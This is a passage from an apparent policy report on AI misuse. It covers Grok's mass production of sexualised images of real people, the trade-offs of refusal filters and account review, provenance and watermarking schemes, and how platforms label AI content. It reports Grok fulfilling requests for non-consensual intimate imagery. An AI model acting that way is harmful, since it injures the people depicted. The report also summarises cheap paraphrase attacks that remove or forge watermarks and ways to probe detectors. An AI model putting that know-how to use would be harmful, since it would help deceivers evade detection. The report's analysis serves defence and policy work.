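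Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, trace the rush of requests to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 41% of the images, about 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, sampled 20,000 images from an 11-day period and judged 12,995 (65%) of them sexualised. At that rate, about three million of the period's 4.6 million images would be sexualised. The centre also estimated that more than 23,000 images showed children.

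On 9 January, X announced that it was limiting image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced a restriction meant to stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Fontana and colleagues then collected public Grok conversations from 19 February to 27 March. In 1,526 (3.05%) of the 50,041 image conversations they could analyse, Grok fulfilled a request for intimate imagery of a real person. The share is 2.94% without the 57 conversations in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

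It would be easy to read this as a fall from 65% to 3%, but the two studies counted different things.

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 19 February to 27 March |
| Unit | One image | One conversation in which Grok made an image |
| What counts | A sexual position, revealing clothes such as swimwear, or suggestive fluids | An explicit request to sexualise a real person, and a picture that complies |
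| Consent | Not examined | Guessed from the wording of the request |
| Result | 65% | 2.94–3.05% |

The centre did not look at the prompts or the original photographs, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its count therefore includes a picture that a woman requested of herself in a bikini, and would include Musk's picture too. Fontana and colleagues would have left out a swimwear picture that nobody had asked Grok to sexualise. They also couldn't retrieve the images from 1,436 conversations, some of which X may have removed for being abusive.

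Definitions alone probably don't explain a twenty-fold difference, but nobody knows how much of it is due to the restrictions. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before January, and a craze that multiplied Grok's output by fourteen would have faded somewhat on its own. Conger and colleagues do report that the number of images fell significantly when X limited the feature to subscribers. They found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* relays reports that the app still undressed real people in images, so some users may have moved from one xAI product to another.

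The February and March figures show that abuse continued after the restrictions. Throughout the period, it usually made up a few per cent of each day's image conversations, with one peak above 6%. About 5% of the confirmed cases involved changing someone's clothing to swimwear, which X had said it would no longer allow.

Grok's position inside X should have made refusals easier. The model had the photograph, the earlier posts and the request, and X knew who was asking and who would see the answer. Fontana and colleagues point out that a request often looks harmless until one considers it alongside the attached pictures, such as a photograph of a woman and another of a costume. They recommend checking the whole conversation before Grok posts anything. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that the model lacks context is much weaker when one company owns both the model and the network.

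### How many honest requests a filter would refuse

Fontana and colleagues' data give an idea of how many wrongful refusals such a check might cause, although their study wasn't about those. They had an AI model, Qwen3.5, read every conversation and look at the pictures. It flagged 2,643 conversations as abuse, and a human reviewer then rejected 1,117 (42%) of those flags. Even so, the model wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the conversations that the reviewer did not count as abuse.

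If X had used this detector to block conversations, it would have refused about three acceptable ones for every four abusive ones. By the earlier inequality, that is worthwhile if an abusive picture does at least three quarters as much harm as a wrong refusal, which it surely does. But if a phishing filter had the same 2.3% error rate and one request in 10,000 came from a phisher, it would refuse about 23,000 honest requests in every million to stop at most 100 phishing emails.

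The 42% figure is uncertain because only one person did the final review, to spare others from seeing the images. Three of the researchers independently labelled a sample of 200, and their agreement was substantial, but they disagreed about whether some pictures were intimate and sometimes about whether the person was real. A provider's filter would have to classify the same kinds of doubtful cases.

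Refusals can also hinder people who study the abuse. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) wanted to use OpenAI's models to help sort requests on a website where people pay for AI images. The models consistently refused to process the most explicit pictures, so the researchers had to classify those requests from their titles and descriptions alone and may have missed some deepfakes.

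### Reviewing the whole account

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to identify a malicious customer afterwards than to judge each request as it comes in. An account may contain hundreds of requests, which together provide more evidence than any single one, and analysts have time to review them. They may also be able to see the finished attack, such as a disinformation campaign that used the model's output. The risk of losing the account or facing prosecution might also deter some people. But in 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor found no reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked, because developers published so little about it.

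The Grok data allow a rough estimate of what closing abusers' accounts could achieve. The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users. Of these, 170 made more than one abusive request and were responsible for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth. If X had closed each account right after its first case, it would have prevented the other 687 cases, or 45%, provided nobody opened a new account. The real share might be higher, since the researchers saw only a sample of each user's requests. But 839 users would still have got their first picture, and one picture may be enough to harm the woman in it.

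Account review is least useful in case A and most useful in case C, the reverse of consent checks. The fraudster in case A may need only one clone and one call, which leaves no pattern to find. Consumer Federation of America's *Speechify's Unfair and Deceptive Practices* (2026) alleges that one user can clone dozens of voices without the company intervening. Cloning that many would justify a review, though an audiobook producer might do the same. OpenAI told Rubinson and Chomnalez that its internal search tools can trace a video back to Sora with high accuracy, which could help in case B. A phisher in case C who writes to hundreds of people looks much like a sales team until someone reports one of the emails. The provider can then search its logs for the text and review the customer's other requests.

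These measures achieve little if a banned customer can return under another name. Consumer Reports told a Senate subcommittee that many of the cloning services it examined collected no identifying information from people who made clones. Collecting it would make bans more effective, but the company would then also hold the identities and complete request histories of all its honest customers.

### What moves to open-weight tools

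People who download an open-weight model can avoid both refusals and account reviews without building anything themselves. Ghosh and colleagues studied Civitai, a website where users share image models and offer a "bounty" for something they want. Among 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025, the most common request was for a LoRA, a small add-on file that steers an existing model towards content it was not trained to produce, such as the face of a particular actress. The average payment was about six dollars.

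Researchers found 323 bounties on Civitai for deepfakes of real people, 289 of them targeting women. Only 24 were openly sexual, but a LoRA made for innocent portraits can be reused for other purposes. Requests continued after Civitai banned bounties involving real people in August 2024. A notice allowing only work-safe images of real people appeared on 86% of the non-sexual deepfake bounties but only 58% of the sexual ones. A fifth of the requesters posted 56% of the deepfake bounties, so a website that hosts such tools could review accounts much as a provider does.

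Civitai extended its ban to the whole site in May 2025, but people had been downloading deepfake add-ons for years, and the ban couldn't remove those files from their computers. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier research that counted nearly 35,000 of these add-ons on the site, with almost 15 million downloads in total.

The developer of an open-weight model can act only before release. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay mentions evidence that, for some harms, leaving material out of the training data can be highly effective. This might work for nudity, at least until someone publishes an add-on that restores the model's ability to generate it. It won't work for phishing, because it would require leaving out emails, and a language model trained without them would be of little use.

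The Civitai study doesn't show how many people turned to open tools because a hosted service had refused them. The Grok episode suggests that many people wouldn't look for another tool after a refusal. Tools for undressing photographs had existed for years. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days. The comparison is loose because videos take more work than pictures, but most of the people who used Grok this way had presumably not been making such images elsewhere a month earlier. A refusal might well have stopped them, but it is much less likely to stop a gang that expects thousands of dollars from one phone call and can get another tool for six dollars.

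## Deciding how AI output should be marked

A provider can mark the pictures, recordings and text its AI generates so that people who come across them later can find out where they came from. It can attach a signed record to the file, hide a watermark in the content, or leave the output unchanged and keep a fingerprint or copy of it in a database. These methods fail in different circumstances, so providers increasingly combine them.

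### Making and checking a provenance record

C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification of the main standard, calls a record a manifest. When an image generator finishes a picture, its software builds the manifest in four steps:

1. It writes statements about the picture, called assertions, for instance that an AI model generated it.
2. It computes a *hash* of the picture, a short string that comes out differently if anybody alters the picture, and includes that as well.
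3. It gathers the assertions into a single claim.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key and attaches the whole package to the file.

An earlier version of the C2PA specification lists the checks in order. The checking software finds the latest manifest, tests the signature and time-stamp, looks up whether anyone has revoked the signer's certificate, and then goes through the assertions. If the picture incorporates older files with their own manifests, the software checks those too. Finally, it compares the picture with the manifest. This last check fails if somebody has changed the pixels without adding a new manifest.

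The certificate ties the key to a named signer. C2PA (2025) uses the same kind of certificate that secures websites. One authority vouches for the signer, and a higher authority vouches for the first. C2PA has published an official list of trusted authorities since January 2024.

Jia and colleagues write that checking the signature shows that nobody has changed the statement since it was signed, but can't reveal events that nobody recorded. A signer can also sign a false statement, so *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) goes too far in saying that the signature can assure people that the signed information is accurate.

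A deceiver rarely needs to forge the record in a file's manifest because the manifest is so easy to remove. A screenshot is a new file with no manifest, and some platforms remove the manifest from uploaded files.

### Watermarks in pictures and sound

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. In a recording, it is a set of changes to the sound wave too faint to hear. Google shares few technical details of SynthID, but published image watermarks work in two main ways.

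Some systems add the watermark to finished content. For images, one neural network spreads a short message, typically 30 to 100 bits, over the whole picture, and a second network reads it back. Other systems add the watermark during generation. Many image generators refine random noise step by step into a picture, so a provider can build a pattern into the noise and later look for its traces. This marks everything the service makes, but somebody who runs an open-weight model can leave out the marking component.

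A hundred-bit watermark can hold an identifier but not a history of edits, so it works well alongside a record attached to the picture. If a screenshot destroys that record, the identifier can help to restore it, according to heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?*. The checker would use the identifier to look up a copy that the provider kept.

### Fingerprints and logs

A *fingerprint* is a condensed description of a picture or recording. Unlike a hash, it stays similar when someone crops or compresses the file, so a provider can compare a suspicious file's fingerprint with those of everything its model has made. A *log* is a word-for-word copy, which suits text better.

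Neither method adds anything to the file that a deceiver could remove. A log could identify an 80-word phishing email, which is too short for a reliable watermark. But only the provider can search its database, which also contains the work of all its honest customers. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) makes both methods optional and does not accept them as a substitute for marks. It also says users must control what the provider logs and for how long. If that lets phishers turn logging off, the log will mostly contain text from honest users.

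### The arithmetic of a text watermark

A watermark can't be hidden in text the way it can in an image's pixels, because every change to text is visible. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the method its models use instead, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from a list of likely ones. After "the weather is cold and", for example, either "grey" or "overcast" would do, and the model normally uses a random number to choose between them. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

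A simpler scheme from the research literature shows the arithmetic. Before each word, the software uses the key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into two random halves, and the model leans towards the favoured half when it has a real choice. A human writer, who doesn't know the key, will use a favoured word about half the time. In 200 words that makes 100 favoured words on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7. Suppose a text contains 130:

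*z* = (130 − 100) / √50 = 4.2

The count is 4.2 standard deviations above the number expected by chance. If the detector flags every text with a *z* of at least 4, it will wrongly flag about 320 of every 10 million human texts. If someone rewrites the marked text until only 112 favoured words remain, *z* falls to (112 − 100) / √50 = 1.7, and the detector misses it. The provider could lower the threshold to 1.7, but the detector would then flag about 450,000 of every 10 million human texts.

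Marks are easier to detect in longer texts because *z* grows with the square root of the number of words. If 65% of the words are favoured, as in the original text, about 180 words give a *z* of 4. After the rewriting, when only 56% are favoured, it takes about 1,100 words. The calculation assumes that each word is an independent draw. Repeated phrases break that assumption, so a detector that ignored repetition would make more mistakes than the formula predicts.

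The watermark also works only where the model has more than one suitable word to choose from. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia*, where only one next word is correct. Computer code offers few choices for the same reason. If a user asks Claude to correct only the grammar of a letter, nearly all the words remain the user's, and the corrections may be too few for the watermark to be detected.

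With a *z* threshold of 4, the detector wrongly flags about 32 in every million unmarked texts. The share of its flags that are wrong also depends on the base rate, as with the shop alarm. Suppose 1% of 10 million texts carry the mark and the detector finds 90% of those. It flags 90,000 texts correctly and about 310 wrongly. Jia and colleagues work out the same case for a detector that looks for traces of AI instead of a deliberate mark. Its false-positive rate is 1%, and fewer than half of its flags are correct. The main advantage of a watermark over such detectors is being able to set a very low false-positive rate in advance.

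### How often marks survive, and how often others can forge them

Jia and colleagues collect results for image watermarks from a shared test called W-Bench. The table gives the percentage of watermarks that the detector still found after each kind of change, when set to wrongly flag one unmarked picture in 1,000. "Likeness" is the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels; higher figures mean the watermark changed the picture less.

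| Watermark | Likeness | AI redraws the picture | AI edits all of it | AI edits part of it | AI turns it into video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN (2019) | 40.4 | 11% | 15% | 46% | 3% |
| StegaStamp (2020) | 29.7 | 92% | 79% | 99% | 31% |
| TrustMark (2023) | 41.3 | 22% | 69% | 68% | 40% |
| VINE-R (2025) | 37.3 | 100% | 93% | 97% | 36% |

StegaStamp survives most edits but alters the picture most, a trade-off that newer methods such as VINE-R have eased. None of the four methods reliably survives conversion to video, which matters for case B because a fabricated clip may begin as a marked still image. The video generator might add its own mark, though only some generators do.

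Ordinary handling is less of a problem for watermarks. WAM, another 2025 watermark, survived common alterations 96–98% of the time. When an AI model redrew the picture with the same content, the rate fell to 56–63%. For PECCAVI, a 2026 competitor, that rate was 85–90%. The review gives no such rate for SynthID, the watermark that matters most in practice, so these figures are only a rough guide to it.

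Search Engine Journal summarises two academic attacks on text watermarks. In the first, researchers forged watermarks by paraphrasing unmarked text. At least 74% of their good paraphrases passed as watermarked, at a setting where only one unmarked text in 1,000 should. In the second, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, paraphrasing defeated seven recent watermarks almost every time, for $0.88 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, removing the watermark from a thousand 200-token phishing emails would cost about 18 cents. Neither team tested Claude's watermark. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the mark and a complete rewrite to remove it.

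Forging a watermark could do more harm than removing one. A politician who wants to dismiss an authentic recording, as Mubarak Ardol did in Sudan, would be much more believable if somebody had added an AI company's watermark to it. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of watermarks for one family of image generators, which found that a single marked picture could be enough to forge the mark. Susser and colleagues report that most current schemes use the same key to write the mark and to read it, so anyone who obtains the detector's key can also forge the mark. This is a good reason to run the detector as an online service and keep the key private.

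None of these tests covers case A. A scammer who plays a cloned voice over a telephone line compresses the audio and may re-record it. Even if a watermark survived, the clerk has no detector to find it during the call. The watermark could still help afterwards, if the firm recorded the call and the police wanted to know which service made the voice.

### What a missing mark proves

Suppose 10% of the files that reach a newsroom are synthetic, 60% of those arrive with a readable mark, and none of the authentic files are marked. The right-hand column shows what happens if the synthetic files come from deceivers, who leave a readable mark on only 5% of them.

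| Out of 1,000 files | 60% marked | 5% marked |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, with a readable mark | 60 | 5 |
| Synthetic, without one | 40 | 95 |
| Authentic | 900 | 900 |
| Synthetic share of the unmarked files | 40 of 940 (4.3%) | 95 of 995 (9.5%) |

Before looking for a mark, the newsroom should have put the chance that a given file was synthetic at 10%. Finding no mark lowers that chance to 4.3% in the first case but only to 9.5% in the second, where the check provides almost no information. The second case is closer to the one a newsroom worries about, because the people most eager to deceive it are the most likely to have removed the mark or used a tool that never added one. An interface that displays "no AI detected" would therefore be misleading. "No mark found" is accurate, though many people will probably read it the same way.

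A missing mark would be more informative if authentic files carried records too. Suppose cameras signed 90% of the 900 authentic files. Only 90 would then arrive with no record, alongside the deceivers' 95, so about half the files without a record would be synthetic. Susser and colleagues point out that this requires nearly everyone to use provenance tools and nearly every site to preserve the records. The 90 authentic files without records would also come under suspicion, and some would belong to people who had removed the record to protect themselves.

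Finding a mark also proves less than people may assume. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive", because Claude may have only translated or converted someone else's work.

### Who can read whose mark

The companies behind several large generators have settled on one watermark, SynthID. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in spreading it. According to the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, Google has made its SynthID detector widely available in Gemini, Chrome and Search.

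A check for one company's mark may not detect another's, even when both use the same technique. When OpenAI adopted SynthID for its images in May 2026, it also previewed a public checking tool, but The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* notes that the measures covered only OpenAI's own products. Anthropic uses Google DeepMind's published method for text but has its own key, which can't show whether another company's model wrote something. Someone checking a paragraph with no visible mark would have to ask each provider in turn.

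Using every available detector also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a newsroom ran its pictures through 20 independent detectors, each with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of authentic pictures would set off at least one of them.

The Commission's Code of Practice addresses this, among other issues. Independent experts drafted it to help providers meet the AI Act's marking duty. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the technical section, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the voice-cloning company Resemble AI. ElevenLabs and xAI are not on the list. The legal duty began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

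The main technical commitments are these:

- **Two marks on most files.** Images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs need signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark.
- **One mark on plain text.** It can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and texts shorter than 200 tokens are exempt.
- **Preservation.** Providers make their best efforts to keep existing metadata when their systems transform a file, and their terms of use forbid customers to remove it deliberately. For open-source models, a notice in the documentation is enough.
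- **Detection.** Each provider supplies a detector, generally free of charge. It may restrict the detector for plain text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers.
- **Testing.** Providers test their marks against ordinary handling, such as compression, cropping, screenshots and translation, and against deliberate removal and forgery.

The Code doesn't set a maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers measure reliability with their own tests, so two companies can both comply even if their failure rates are very different. The exemption for short texts is technically sensible, since 200 tokens is about the length at which the worked example just reached its threshold, but it also exempts many of the emails in case C.

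By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together. They can adopt a standard way of passing a query to the right detector, or add a *signpost*, an openly readable mark that shows which detector software should use. They can also build a shared detector that other signatories may join, or find another solution that works about as well. A signpost would spare the newsroom most of those 20 checks and most of the extra false positives. If a deceiver removed the signpost, the newsroom would have to run all the checks.

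In *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Paul Friedl argues that the Code gives too little thought to malicious users. Wider access to a detector makes it easier for a deceiver to test altered files until one passes. The Code makes public access the default for images, audio and video, where Friedl thinks determined deceivers have the most to gain. But restricting detectors to fewer people would take them away from those who have to judge whether a picture is AI-generated. The Code also encourages providers to limit the number of queries to curb misuse, while regulators, journalists and researchers keep unlimited access. That seems a better compromise, although a patient attacker could get round the limits.

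Friedl also wants large providers to share responsibility for *forensic detection*, which looks for traces of AI in files that carry no mark. The Code leaves it optional because its drafters considered the technology immature. The results in Jia and colleagues' review mostly support the drafters' view. On fakes that had been re-digitised, for example by photographing a screen, established methods based on frequency patterns or reconstruction reached only 0.1–46% accuracy, though one based on texture reached about 80%. Still, Friedl is right that nothing else in the Code can detect a synthetic file that never had a mark.

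### Names that travel with the file

A record that a model made a picture doesn't have to identify the person who requested the picture. But an extension to the C2PA format, described in the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*, can tie a named person to the statements in the record so firmly that they can't plausibly deny the connection later. This helps photographers who want credit and could seriously harm a source who wants to stay anonymous.

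WITNESS, a human rights group that generally supports transparency rules for AI, explores the danger in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, quotes one of its scenarios. A documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled software because her distributors require it. She enters her name and email address during installation, and the software adds them to every file she exports. The setting that would stop this is in a menu she has never opened. When she films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, the file includes her name.

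The filmmaker is hypothetical, and she used no AI. A bad default setting exposes her identity, which a developer could fix by leaving identity out unless the user adds it. Other risks in the report are harder to fix. A government could require journalists to register before their work can carry a valid record, without any change to the C2PA specification. Someone could also reconstruct months of a photographer's movements by collecting the times, places and device numbers from their published pictures, even if no single picture revealed much. WITNESS (2026) groups the dangers into regulatory misuse, capture of the system's design, and careless implementation, and calls for safeguards before harm occurs.

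Watermarks can identify people too. Susser and colleagues warn that a provider could give each account its own watermark in images and video, which have plenty of room for one. They suspect that usefulness for surveillance could become the main commercial reason to adopt such watermarks. Plain text has much less room for identifying information, and Anthropic states that its text watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the chat.

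The Code partly addresses these concerns. It encourages providers to leave personal details out of the metadata and to store separately any that a user requests. It also requires detection services to delete the files people submit, because otherwise a journalist who checks a leaked video would reveal having it. But these commitments bind only the AI providers that sign. The filmmaker's editing software might come from a company that hasn't signed, and a government that wanted names wouldn't follow a voluntary European code.

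The safest rule for a provider is to record which tool produced the output, but not who used it. Jia and colleagues similarly recommend that, when attribution matters, providers reveal no more than the claim requires and keep the information only as long as necessary. Investigators can still use the provider's account records to identify a fraudster, but they have to request those records, whereas anyone who opens a file can see a name stored in it.

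### One mark for fraud and translation

Masnick raised a different objection to Anthropic's announcement in August 2026, arguing that a yes-or-no mark puts non-native English speakers and disabled people who use these tools for legitimate reasons in the same category as fraudsters. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) made the same point about press officers, whose own drafts could carry an AI signature after Claude cleaned them up.

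Anthropic explains that a light proofread may leave too few of Claude's words for a watermark to be detected. A translation carries the full watermark, because Claude chooses every word. If a nurse writes a job application in Tagalog and has Claude translate it into English, the result is as heavily marked as an application Claude invented. A competing applicant who is a native English speaker and needed only a few commas moved may have no detectable mark. The detector is correct in both cases, but the nurse could be at a disadvantage because of what an employer might conclude from the mark.

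There is already some evidence that people resent such conclusions. Susser and colleagues report that Meta reversed part of its labelling policy after users complained that it labelled their retouched photographs as if AI had made them from scratch.

A more detailed mark could help with files. The Code encourages providers to record what the AI did, such as removing an object, and a detector may show which part of a picture changed. A text watermark can't show whether the model translated a text or invented it, because it records only that the model chose the words. Limited access to Anthropic's text detector offers some protection for now. It is open to regulators, the press, researchers, educational organisations and certain other groups, so the nurse's employer probably can't use it. A university can, and Anthropic plans to widen access. If it does, the detector's result should at least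 list translation as a possible explanation.

### Measuring flows of synthetic content

Susser and colleagues think that both enthusiasts and critics have focused on the wrong use for marks. They accept that watermarks are brittle, and that a professor or a social media user will often misread a statistical result about one file. They propose using the marks to estimate how much synthetic content is in circulation, much as epidemiologists test sewage to track a disease in a town without testing each resident.

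The numbers from the text watermark show why this can work. Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, and 2,000 of them are AI-written texts that students have reworked until they contain about 112 favoured words in 200. The university sets the threshold at 112. It catches about half of the 2,000, plus 4.5% of the 8,000 human essays:

1,000 + 360 = 1,360 flagged essays

Disciplining those 1,360 students would be indefensible, since more than a quarter of them did nothing wrong. But the university can still use the total to estimate how many essays were reworked AI text. It would expect 450 flags if humans had written every essay, and about 5,000 if every essay were reworked AI text. The actual count is a fifth of the way from the first number to the second, which correctly puts the share of reworked AI essays at 20%. The university could then change how it assesses students without accusing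 anyone.

The estimate depends on knowing how often the detector catches a reworked essay. Susser and colleagues consider the measurement largely calibrated by design, because the provider controls both the mark and the detector. That holds for text straight from the model, but the provider doesn't know how thoroughly students rewrite it. If the detector really caught 40% of the AI essays, the same calculation would give about 16% instead of 20%.

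They also argue that removing marks at scale would be complicated even for skilled attackers. This seems doubtful for text, where removal costs $0.88 per million tokens. Their stronger argument is that most people have little reason to remove a mark that nobody will use against them. But users have to believe that nobody will, and a university that only counts marks this year could start punishing individuals next year.

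Most of the material in a count of synthetic content will be honest, so the count still does not measure deception. It is more useful when applied to material already known to be fraudulent. A mail provider, for example, could pool the phishing emails that its customers report. In the simple scheme, a 50-word email with 56% favoured words has a *z* of 0.8, which is worthless as evidence. A hundred different emails like it have a combined *z* of 8.5, though near-copies of one email would add much less. The result would not identify who sent any particular message, but it could show whether phishers were using a given company's hosted model, and so whether that company's refusals and account reviews were stopping them.

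## Deciding what platforms and carriers should do

A mark on a video makes no difference to the audience until somebody reads it, and on social media the platform can read it before anyone watches. Platforms, mail providers and telephone companies can also act on information that no mark contains, such as who sent something and how many people are receiving it. These are their main options:

| Measure | Usual trigger | Who can object |
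|---|---|---|
| Label a post | The uploader's declaration, a provenance mark or a classifier | The uploader, on a few platforms |
| Reduce its reach | A classifier's score or users' reports | The uploader, if they notice |
| Withhold advertising money | Undisclosed or mass-produced AI content | The channel's owner, though some decisions are final |
| Remove it | A report, a legal notice or a breach of the platform's rules | The uploader, and sometimes a person whose report failed |
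| Suspend the account | Serious or repeated breaches | The account holder |
| Screen advertisements | An advertiser opens an account or submits an advertisement | The advertiser, by asking for another review |
| Filter mail | A failed sender check, a dangerous link or suspicious wording | The recipient, who can look in the spam folder |
| Authenticate calls | Any call between companies that support it | The caller, through the telephone company |

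Platforms need different amounts of evidence to label a video, remove it or stop recommending it. A valid provenance record is enough to label a video as AI-generated, but not to remove it, because it may be satire or a candidate's authorised translation. Removal requires evidence about what the video claims or whom it harms. A platform can act on weaker evidence if the action is easy to reverse. For example, it could stop recommending a video of a supposed bombing for two hours while a fact-checker looks for other footage.

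### Rules and appeals on 40 platforms

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined what 40 popular platforms had published about AI content by mid-2025. Twenty-seven had rules that mentioned it. The most common approach, used by 25 platforms, was to apply existing bans on things like impersonation, scams and non-consensual nudity to AI content. This approach suits case B, the fabricated news video, because a moderator who can show that the bombing never happened doesn't have to prove that AI made the footage. Eighteen platforms had policies on disclosure or labels, and six restricted earning money from AI content.

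Thirteen platforms said they added labels automatically, but only Pinterest and Vimeo described a way to appeal an AI label on human-made work. TikTok told users they couldn't remove an automatic label. Gao and colleagues found no way to appeal decisions about AI and money. Medium, a site for essays and stories, said it would not reconsider decisions to expel writers from its payment programme for putting AI text behind a paywall. Some platforms may accept appeals that they don't advertise. EU law also lets users complain to a platform that has removed or demoted their post, cut off their income or suspended their account, but it isn't clear that this covers labels.

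As a compromise, YouTube lets creators remove labels added by the AI detector it introduced in May 2026, but not labels based on more reliable signals (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, *Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). Honest creators can therefore remove the labels that are most likely to be wrong. The maker of a fabricated video can also remove its label, so the policy will only work if YouTube penalises people who remove accurate labels. YouTube was one of five platforms in Gao and colleagues' study that already threatened penalties for repeatedly failing to disclose AI content.

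People who want something taken down may also need a way to appeal. Users of Facebook and Instagram can take some disputes to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation. In two decisions in September 2026, the Board criticised Meta for poorly protecting users from harmful deepfakes, especially those used to harass refugees and women, according to MediaPost's *Meta Must Do More To Protect Users From Deepfakes, Oversight Board Says* (2026).

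### Reach and money

An AI label on YouTube doesn't reduce a video's recommendations or advertising income, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*. If it did, honest creators would have a reason to hide their use of AI.

Some platforms do limit the reach of AI content for other reasons. Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* reports that in July 2026 LinkedIn began recommending posts less often if its classifiers identified them as "AI slop" (low-quality, mass-produced AI content). In August, Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos on its Spotlight feed. YouTube had already closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers in January, under its policy on inauthentic content.

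These rules all test whether a real person helped make the content, which is a poor guide to whether it deceives anyone. A propagandist who edits a fabricated war video by hand could pass, while an obviously fantastical cartoon might fail. Cutting off advertising money also deters only people who publish to earn it. It could put a content farm out of business, but it would hardly affect a foreign government that pays for propaganda.

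Sometimes a service can control only how far a message spreads. WhatsApp can't read its users' encrypted messages, so it can't label a fabricated video in a private chat. But it can count how often a message has been forwarded, and it lets users send a much-forwarded message to only one chat at a time, which slows true videos as much as false ones.

### Testing whether platforms read the marks

On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested whether platforms automatically label AI-generated content. They used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded all 17 to Instagram, TikTok and X, and only the eight videos to YouTube. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

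Missing marks explain little of this failure, since 15 of the 17 files carried machine-readable signals. The other two, both from the generator Luma, had only a visible watermark. Excluding Luma's files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads (65%). They labelled all seven uploads from Google's Gemini but only one of the seven from Kling AI, whose files contained metadata but no C2PA record. X labelled nothing from Meta's generator or from CapCut, which belongs to TikTok's owner.

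Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, had already run two larger tests. In the first, in September 2025, five platforms labelled only 169 of the 516 posts that Indicator published. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports the second, which used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI in March 2026. The table compares the two tests.

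| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

Instagram seems to have improved enormously, but the two tests used different tools and files, and Indicator found that even the upload device affected the result. The kind of mark that Instagram reads may partly explain the difference. *AI disclosure on social media*, by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, analysed the March results. Meta's generator wrote "AI-generated" in an ordinary metadata field, while Google and OpenAI put the same statement in a C2PA record. Instagram apparently read the field and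 ignored C2PA, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret the version of C2PA that Google used. By September, Instagram was labelling everything the researchers had made with Gemini and OpenAI's tools, so it had probably started to read C2PA or a watermark.

Progress can also reverse. YouTube labelled all of OpenAI's output in March but missed the one OpenAI video in the September test. One video proves little, but it is a reason to repeat these inexpensive tests regularly. IPTC recommends that every generator write both kinds of metadata, which would be easier than persuading every platform to read both.

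### What platforms remove from the file

Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their posts, where the platforms allowed it, and checked them for marks again. Most of the original provenance signals were gone, except for the marks that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools can detect, presumably because those tools look for a watermark in the pixels. TikTok consistently attached a new C2PA record to content it had labelled, and YouTube sometimes did.

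This matters in case B because people download videos from one platform and repost them on another. TikTok says it detects AI content from elsewhere by reading C2PA metadata. If somebody saves a fabricated bombing video from Instagram and posts it on TikTok, the C2PA record has probably been lost, even though the uploader wasn't trying to hide that the video was AI-generated. TikTok could still find a watermark, but only if it looks for one.

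Platforms that remove metadata to protect users' privacy could delete only the personal details and keep the statement that AI made the file. TikTok's new records show that a large platform can attach such a statement to a download.

### How many deepfakes in the feed carry a label

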